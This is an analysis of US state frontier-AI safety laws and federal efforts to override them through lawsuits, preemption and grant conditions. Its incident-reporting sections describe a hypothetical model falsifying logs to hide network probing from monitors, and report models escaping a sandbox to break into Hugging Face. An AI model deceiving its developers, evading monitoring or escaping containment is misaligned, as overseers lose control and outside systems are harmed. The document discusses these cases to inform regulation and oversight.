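# Can States Remain a Venue for Frontier AI Safety Law Under Federal Funding Pressure?

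## State law, federal supremacy and the campaign against state AI laws

Frontier-model laws are state statutes that put safety, transparency or incident-reporting duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State law usually defines such a model by the computing power used to train it. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws, whose common core is transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable. On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (the December 2025 order), which directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws through lawsuits, administrative action and conditions on grants. Whether states can keep making law for frontier AI depends on the legal force of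 each method, which in turn depends on much older rules dividing power between the federal government and the states.

### State power and federal supremacy

American states can regulate companies without permission from Washington. The Constitution lists Congress's powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves legislative power outside that list to the states. State legislatures have always used this general authority, which lawyers call the police power, to protect residents' health and safety. A state's law can also apply to companies with headquarters elsewhere, so a San Francisco developer with customers in Albany has to follow New York's rules when it deals with them.

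The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and requires state judges to apply them over contrary state law. The delegates who met in 1787 also considered the Virginia Plan, which would have let Congress veto state laws, according to the Constitution Annotated's *Article VI—Supreme Law* (2022). Because they chose a rule for judges instead, a dispute over a state law tends to end up in court, where the challenger must identify a valid federal law and show that the state law conflicts with it.

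Courts call this displacement preemption. In express preemption, a federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, a court infers displacement that the statute does not spell out, either because federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, or because the state law conflicts with federal law. A state law conflicts with federal law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs a federal objective. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has presumed that federal law does not displace state law unless that was the "clear and manifest ...". Federal regulations can also preempt state law, but generally only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject, as Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, written for the research group LawAI.

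Congress can override state laws, but under the anticommandeering rule the federal government may not require a state to make, repeal or carry out a law. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down a federal ban on states authorizing sports betting. According to Justia's summary of the opinion, there is no difference between compelling a state to enact a law and prohibiting it from enacting one. The sports leagues and the federal government had argued that the ban was ordinary preemption, but the majority replied that preemption needs a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors" (quoted in SCOTUSblog).

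For AI, this mainly constrains how Congress drafts a statute. Congress can preempt state law by giving developers duties, or a right to be free of certain state duties, but probably not by simply telling legislatures to pass no AI laws. As a middle course, it can let states keep regulating an activity only if they conform to federal standards (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

Unlike preemption, conditions on federal grants bind only the states that take the money. Congress may offer such grants under its constitutional power to spend for the "general Welfare". If Congress validly preempted every state duty to report AI safety incidents, the duty would end even in states that objected, and a developer could stop filing reports. If Congress instead offered a grant only to states without such a duty, a state could turn down the grant and continue to fine developers that failed to report.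 Courts limit these offers, because financial pressure can become coercion when it leaves a state no real choice but to accept. And since the spending power belongs to Congress, an agency that adds its own condition must find authority for it in a statute.

The dormant Commerce Clause limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, and it bars states from discriminating against that commerce or unduly burdening it. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) invoke the doctrine against state AI bills in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses inside their borders, and that congressional inaction does not entitle states to fill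 the gap with "sweeping AI laws".

Bullock finds this argument unconvincing. Its strongest precedent is *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down even a nondiscriminatory law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the rule in that case required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona and was unrelated to safety. On Bullock's reading, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) largely confined the doctrine to laws that purposely favor in-state businesses, and even opponents of the state AI laws usually concede that these laws do not. Their remaining argument, about burden, would require a judge to reweigh costs and benefits that a legislature has already weighed.

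### What the December 2025 order directs

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, not a statute. This one, Bullock writes, "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". State enforcement continues "unless and until a court enjoins" a particular law or provision, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI*. The closing section of the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), confines agencies to what is "consistent with applicable law", so any power an agency uses against a state has to come from somewhere other than the order.

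In Sections 1 and 2, Trump complains of a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes, state laws that embed "ideological bias" in models, and states that regulate beyond their borders. He then declares a one-sentence policy to sustain and enhance American AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials have to judge state laws against that sentence, which leaves them a good deal of discretion.

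The only state law singled out in Trump's order is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November 2025 had also criticized California's frontier-model law, SB 53, and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. Trump signed a version without either passage. Bullock thought the cut lowered the likelihood of federal action against SB 53 and similar laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

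Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. It suggests two grounds for suing: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also covers any law the attorney general judges to be otherwise unlawful.

Section 4 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, as well as laws to refer to the task force. It had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Frontier-model laws are largely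 disclosure laws, so they are more likely to be listed for compelling disclosure than for altering outputs.

Section 5(a) ties the list to funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal grant program of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021. Trump instructed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, to issue a notice, also within 90 days, making states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Non-deployment funds are the money left over after a state has funded its construction projects, and Bullock cites an estimate that they will total more than $21 billion.

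Section 5(b) is much broader and has no deadline. Every agency must assess its discretionary grants and determine whether it may reserve them for states that do not enact a conflicting AI law. A state that already has such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant's performance period. The section does not require agencies to impose these conditions. According to Bullock, the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. He expects most programs to be unaffected, because Congress did not anticipate that agencies would use them to deter state AI regulation.

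Section 6 directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, to open a proceeding on whether the agency should set national reporting and disclosure rules for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is the closest in subject to the frontier-model laws, but Bullock doubts that any statute gives the FCC such authority. Section 7 requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, though such a statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself.

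Under section 8, two White House advisers must draft a recommendation to Congress for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". Frontier-model safety is not among the named exceptions. As Bullock points out, the exceptions apply only to section 8. They do not protect a child-safety law from the task force or from a grant condition.

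### The Commerce Department's list and the other results

Commerce missed its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that the department had not completed or publicly announced the list or the BEAD notice, and that the FTC statement was also late. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote on June 22 that Commerce "has yet to publish" its evaluation.

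The later evidence is indirect but points the same way. NTIA issued a notice about leftover BEAD money on September 3, but it concerned homes and businesses that still lacked service, and an agency spokesperson put off other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that states were still waiting for that guidance on September 30. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not include a Commerce list.

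So Commerce has very likely not published a list or formally named the California, New York or Illinois law as onerous. It could have published one quietly in the autumn, but because some $21 billion depends on the list, the states and the trade press would very likely have noticed.

The absence of the list has practical effects because other parts of the order depend on it. The BEAD condition covers only states with laws that Commerce has identified under section 4, so it currently covers none. The FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes the list. The task force can still sue over any state AI law it considers unlawful, and the review of discretionary grants extends to any law that conflicts with the order's policy, listed or not. States cannot sue under the order to enforce the March deadline, because under section 9 the order creates no right enforceable against the United States.

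| Instruction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force (section 3) | January 10, 2026 | Established January 9, 2026 | Washington Legal Foundation |
| Commerce list of onerous laws (section 4) | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22; no sign of it since | Washington Legal Foundation |
| BEAD notice on AI laws (section 5(a)) | March 11, 2026 | Not issued by June 22; the September 3 notice concerns unserved locations | Broadband Breakfast |
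| Review of other discretionary grants (section 5(b)) | None | No result among the year's main federal moves as of November 29 | Broadband Breakfast |
| FCC proceeding (section 6) | 90 days after the list | Deadline not yet running | Axios |
| FTC policy statement (section 7) | March 11, 2026 | Proposed version out for comment after a 2–0 vote on July 1; still a proposal on November 29 | Broadband Breakfast |
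| Legislative recommendation (section 8) | None | Four-page framework on March 20; no statute | Axios |

The administration has also applied pressure in ways the order does not mention. Axios reported that White House staff called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. This is limited evidence that federal pressure works, because Colorado's governor had himself criticized the act and, Bullock notes, had supported federal preemption to be rid of it. Elsewhere, legislatures continued to act despite the order. Six months after Trump signed it, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that states were regulating AI more, though with narrower bills than before. Some of those bills address what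 developers must do to prevent an AI-caused catastrophe.

A federal statute, a valid agency rule or a court judgment can make a state law unenforceable. Losing a grant leaves the law in place but gives the legislature a reason to reconsider it. The two effects can overlap. Under section 5(b), a state would receive money in return for promising not to enforce its own statute, and defending a lawsuit costs a state money even if it wins. The question for each federal method is therefore whether it could stop a state from enforcing a frontier-model law or would only make the law more burdensome to keep.

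## The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first frontier-model law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois then passed laws that copy much of its wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to another law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so in December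 2026 only California can enforce a frontier-model law.

### Which companies and which risks

The full texts are in AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry most of the duties, because the California legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

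Training compute is easy to measure, but it becomes outdated as a proxy for danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend changes to the act's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must align the definitions with any in federal law, to the extent that doing so fits the act's purposes.

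The three laws cover only "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. None of the laws covers a hiring model that discriminates, the kind of system Colorado set out to regulate.

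### What the laws require

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and handles risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

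The statutes all leave each company to decide how much risk is too much, and a company becomes liable if it breaks the thresholds it has set. A company could therefore limit its liability by promising little. Publicity constrains this, as does a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must list basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Release means making the model available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it. A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, but a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk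 from internal use, by default every three months.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | At or before release | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
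| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who handle safety-incident risk | None in the act | Same staff, plus a wider ban on retaliation |
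| Company registration | None | Every two years, with a share of running costs | Every year, with a share of running costs |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration failures | Attorney general; the agency for registration failures |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit, January 1, 2028 |

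Illinois differs most from the other two states in requiring an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a duty "with no analog in California or New York law". The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and transparency duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

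A company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass the audit. Still, the audit gives an outsider access to the evidence behind the company's public claims, and officials in California and New York can read the published report without passing audit laws of their own.

New York's legislature originally included an audit too. Lawmakers dropped it after months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The technology industry also lobbied Illinois legislators hard, although Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in.

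New York's new office in its financial regulator can also write rules, which may matter more. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, whereas in California the duties change mostly through legislation.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on an unrelated team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Covered employees, though, get fairly strong protection. They can sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees, and once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence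 that it would have acted the same way regardless. By contrast, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their frontier-model laws. Illinois, however, amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. In all three states the main civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine for failing to do so.

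### One incident under three laws

Larkfield is an invented company with headquarters in San Francisco and customers in all three states. It trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $2 billion last year, which makes it a large frontier developer under all three states' laws. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers discover that a model they use internally for coding has been falsifying its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring system that it was probing the networks of electric utilities. Nobody is hurt, and the deception did not occur in a test meant to provoke it.

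Whether Larkfield has to report depends on the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three statutes. The definition covers theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights, and loss of control of a model, but in both cases only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkfield's model fits this last description, assuming the company accepts that probing utilities makes a major cyberattack more likely.

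By 9 a.m. on Thursday, Larkfield must report to the New York office, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Illinois attorney general. It has until March 21 to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports must contain nearly the same facts (the date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description), so one document could go to all four recipients, and a cautious company would probably send it to California on Thursday too. If the engineers learned at noon on Tuesday that the model was about to cut power to a hospital, they would have until noon on Wednesday to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. A single call could in principle meet this requirement under all three laws.

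If Larkfield reported to none of the three states, it would risk penalties of up to $1 million in each, or 0.15% of its revenue in total. A second failure could bring penalties of $7 million across the three states, because the limit triples in New York and Illinois. The public would not see the reports, which are exempt from open-records laws. Each state will publish annual anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

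### When federal compliance counts

All three legislatures expected that the federal government might act later, and each included a way for federal compliance to count toward state requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and which aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. Meeting that standard satisfies California's incident-reporting section, and failing to meet it violates California law. Because guidance documents qualify, California could fine a developer for not following a federal document that no federal agency enforces.

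The substitution covers only incident reporting, so a developer in California would still have to provide its framework and transparency reports. New York's clause works the same way, except that the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report when filing it. In Illinois, federal compliance can substitute for the entire act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

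A weak federal standard would not trigger any of this. If the FCC set a light national disclosure rule, as the December 2025 order contemplates, the state agencies could refuse to designate it, and the state duties would continue unless the rule validly preempted them.

SB 53 has two further clauses on federal law. One provides that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true anyway. Under the other, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. On its face, this would let a federal agency buying an AI model override SB 53, without a statute, rule or lawsuit, by including a confidentiality term that forbids the developer to report incidents involving that model. A court would have to decide how far such a term could reach. The New York and Illinois acts contain no equivalent.

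### SB 53's first year

There is little public record of enforcement. The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily before 2026, as SB 53's findings acknowledge, so their existence is poor evidence that the law works. But a company can no longer quietly drop or rewrite its framework. OpenAI has been revising its safety rules since the summer, and it must now publish any material change to its framework, with a justification.

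Nobody outside the state government knows how many incident reports California has received. The first summary, which will be anonymized, is due from January 1, 2027. California has probably not penalized anyone yet. The attorney general can collect penalties only by suing, and a suit would be public. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a survey dated November 17, lists no such case.

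Much of what SB 53 requires is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own risk management and the state checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think California's early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its oversight for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law had already missed one highly publicized incident by the time the report was published.

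### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. They reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although no California rule required it to, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

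*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the harm was nowhere near the statute's figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The only remaining provision covers models that deceive their developers, and the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. A model's ability to escape a sandbox and hack a company arguably demonstrates such a risk, but the provision would still not apply unless the model had deceived its developer, which an escape and attack do not necessarily involve.

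The models being unreleased explains at most part of the gap, because SB 53's incident reports explicitly cover internal use and its reporting duty does not depend on deployment. The more important obstacle is that the definition requires physical injury, a catastrophe or a particular kind of deception, so a serious near miss can fall outside it. New York and Illinois copied the definition word for word, so their laws would not have covered the break-in either. New York's rulemaking office could perhaps close the gap by requiring extra reports, but California and Illinois would more likely need new legislation.

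On August 21, OpenAI asked that SB 53, the California law it had once opposed, "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to Constantin, developers would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. The amendment would replace a test based on mass harm with one that the Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met.

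OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for the rule, since it had already disclosed its incident and had little to lose if its competitors had to do the same. But a company that wanted no state regulation would be unlikely to ask a state for more, and Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to SB 53.

The request came ten days before the end of California's two-year legislative session, and the legislature did not rewrite the incident definition. It did pass two auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader Wiener bill that would have required safety testing, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. According to Pho, Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted that version.

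Newsom then revived parts of it. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In late October legislators questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for comprehensive safeguards, as Leathley reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). The administration issued its recommendations on November 18.

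California's proposals go much further than disclosure. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline state standards for all AI companies and testing by outside experts throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that an urgency clause would bring it into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

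### SB 813 and voluntary verification

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of state-credentialed auditors called independent verification organizations, which will assess AI systems for safety and risk. By May 1, 2027, California must publish the criteria for choosing them. AB 1405 creates a registry that anyone who audits AI systems must join from 2029, and sets standards for auditors' independence and reporting.

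Neither law requires a developer to submit to an audit. SB 813 works through lawsuits instead. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the developer's participation in verification is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, in the wording Moses quotes. The developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took care, and the plaintiff can answer that the audit was shallow or missed the problem. How many companies volunteer will depend on how much they fear such suits and how much weight they expect juries to give a certificate. A stronger legal shield would have drawn in more companies, but it would also have let developers use bad audits to escape liability for bad products.

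California is thus building up a supply of auditors that developers will need under Illinois law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual audit, and they could hire an auditor with California credentials if it also meets the Illinois rules on independence. Because SB 813 is voluntary, a federal challenger will find much less of a burden on developers to attack in it than in a mandatory audit.

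### Whether states should be doing this

The practical argument for state action starts from Congress's inaction. Developers hold most of the information about what their models can do, and without some legal duty to disclose, the public learns of a dangerous incident only when the company chooses to announce it. The summer of 2026 provided a concrete example. Newsom makes the argument politically, accusing Trump of leaving regulation to the companies themselves. The Carnegie report makes it more carefully. Ziosi and colleagues argue that policymakers do not yet know which rules would work, and that waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. In the meantime, SB 53 generates evidence that a later federal law could draw on. AEI, a think tank that published a comparison of the three laws in October, also considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because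 the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Supporters can also argue that the usual complaint about a patchwork is weak here, because the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and most of the framework duties are identical. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Since developers release the same models nationwide, the three laws have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also describes the result as essentially a national framework, reached without federal action.

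Opponents object that three legislatures, which answer only to the voters of their own states, have set safety policy for companies and users everywhere. The harms the statutes define are national, since a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid would not be confined to one state. Federal agencies hold most of the expertise needed to judge such threats, much of it classified, but the statutes send incident reports elsewhere. California may pass a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to. A state emergency office could therefore hold the first written warning of a national security threat while no federal agency had a legal right to receive it.

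Separate state repositories also give foreign intelligence services more places to look for accounts of how the best models fail. The laws are also less uniform than they appear. Larkfield's reports on one incident had four recipients and two main deadlines, and Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, still describe an emerging patchwork of laws.

The strength of this argument depends on the power in question. Companies can comply with several states' disclosure rules fairly easily. They can file similar reports in three states, and none of the filings stops a customer in Texas from using their models. A shutdown order is harder to confine to one state. A model that runs from shared data centers may be hard to turn off for Californians alone, and hospitals or federal agencies elsewhere could depend on it. Two states could also give opposite orders. The argument for national control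 is therefore much stronger against Newsom's November proposals than against SB 53.

The case for the states is stronger for the laws now on the books. The national argument is for a federal system of reporting and expert review, which does not exist. Removing state duties before Congress creates one would give federal agencies no more information than they have now and leave the public with less. If Congress does create one, the equivalence clauses already let federal reports replace state incident reports. The better criticisms concern details that legislatures could fix, such as the lack of any duty to forward reports of serious incidents to the federal government. First Amendment objections to compelled disclosure are a separate matter for the courts.

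Grant conditions place the financial loss on a state and its residents rather than on the companies it regulates. Under all three laws the companies carry the duties, and in New York and Illinois they also cover the cost of running the program. If the federal government withheld a grant because of SB 53, California and the residents the grant was meant to serve would lose the money, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose nothing. If California stopped enforcing the law to keep the grant, the developers would be free of its duties even if they had never sued or asked for relief. A framework on a company's website is as useful to a reader in Ohio as to one in Sacramento, so a legislature under funding pressure has to weigh a safety benefit that the whole country shares against a loss that falls on its own residents.

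## The drinking-age and Medicaid rulings on grant conditions

Most of the law on how far Congress can use grants to change state policy comes from two Supreme Court rulings. In 1987 the Court ruled against South Dakota and let Congress withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it stopped the federal government from cutting off existing Medicaid money to states that refused to expand the program. A state that lost a grant over its frontier-model law would argue that its case resembles the 2012 one, and the federal government would argue that it resembles the 1987 one.

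### South Dakota and the drinking age

In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold a percentage of highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy beer of up to 3.2% alcohol, stood to lose 5% of its money under certain highway programs. It sued, arguing mainly that the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, left drinking ages to the states.

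In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the federal government. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion did not decide whether Congress could set a national drinking age directly. He reasoned that Congress had only offered an incentive, and that it may use grants to pursue aims outside its other listed powers. He also relied on a 1947 case in which Oklahoma objected that a grant condition invaded its sovereignty, and the Court answered that the state could simply refuse to yield.

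This reasoning limits how much the anticommandeering rule can protect a state with an AI law. Under *Dole*, Congress can probably offer California money to repeal SB 53, as long as the offer stays within the limits in Rehnquist's opinion.

One limit is that the spending must serve the general welfare. Courts defer heavily to Congress on what qualifies, and the Supreme Court has not found any federal spending to fall short since 1937, as four justices noted in the Medicaid case. An AI condition would almost certainly meet this requirement.

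Congress must also state a condition clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. South Dakota did not dispute that the drinking-age law was clear.

The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program the money pays for. Rehnquist cautiously noted that earlier cases had only suggested this limit "without significant elaboration". He thought the drinking age passed easily, because safe interstate travel is one of the main purposes of highway spending. A presidential commission had found that young people were driving to drink in neighboring states with lower drinking ages, then driving home.

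Another part of the Constitution may independently bar a condition. South Dakota argued that the Twenty-first Amendment barred the drinking-age condition, but Rehnquist read this limit as stopping Congress only from paying states to violate the Constitution, for example by inflicting cruel and unusual punishment. Raising the drinking age would violate nobody's rights. The same is true of ending enforcement of California's SB 53, so this limit gives frontier-model laws little protection.

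Finally, an offer can be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion", a phrase Rehnquist took from a 1937 ruling on unemployment insurance. South Dakota cited the law's success in getting states to change their drinking ages as evidence of coercion, but Rehnquist replied that success does not prove coercion. The state would lose only 5% of the money from specified highway programs, which he called "relatively mild encouragement".

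### Clear notice

The notice rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981). Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with mental disabilities sued over abuse and inhumane conditions. They relied on a federal funding statute whose bill of rights referred to "appropriate treatment" in the "least restrictive" environment. The Court compared grants to contracts. A state is bound only if it accepts the terms voluntarily and knowingly, so Congress must state them unambiguously. This statute did not clearly make paying for such treatment a condition of the money, so the Court refused to read that duty into it.

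The clear notice rule also affects private suits over grant conditions. Listwa and Flaherty (2025) explain in *Contract Law for the Spending Clause* that a plaintiff can get damages under a conditional funding statute only if the statute's terms gave the state clear notice of its obligations. They think lower courts have applied the rule in a problematic way, and their main example is a dispute over transgender athletes in Connecticut school sports.

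An AI condition could easily be unclear. Suppose Congress offered a grant only to states without "onerous" AI laws, the word used in the December 2025 order. Illinois could not tell from that word whether its annual audit requirement was acceptable, or whether it would have to drop incident reporting as well. A condition that named SB 315 or described the forbidden duties would give Illinois fair notice. Clear drafting would fix this defect, but the condition could still be coercive or unrelated to the grant.

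### O'Connor's dissent

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in *South Dakota v. Dole*. She accepted the majority's list of limits but called its application of the relatedness limit "cursory and unconvincing." She thought the drinking-age law covered too much, because it stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, and too little, because teenagers accounted for only a small part of the drunk-driving problem. She quoted a senator's figure that people over 21 were involved in 84% of alcohol-related highway deaths.

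O'Connor also worried about where the majority's reasoning led. Congress can insist that a highway it pays for be safe, but almost anything in a state's social or economic life has some connection to road travel. Congress might make highway money depend on moving a state's capital by arguing that officials should work near an interstate. The government's lawyer had conceded at argument that Congress could not condition a grant on a state adopting a one-chamber legislature.

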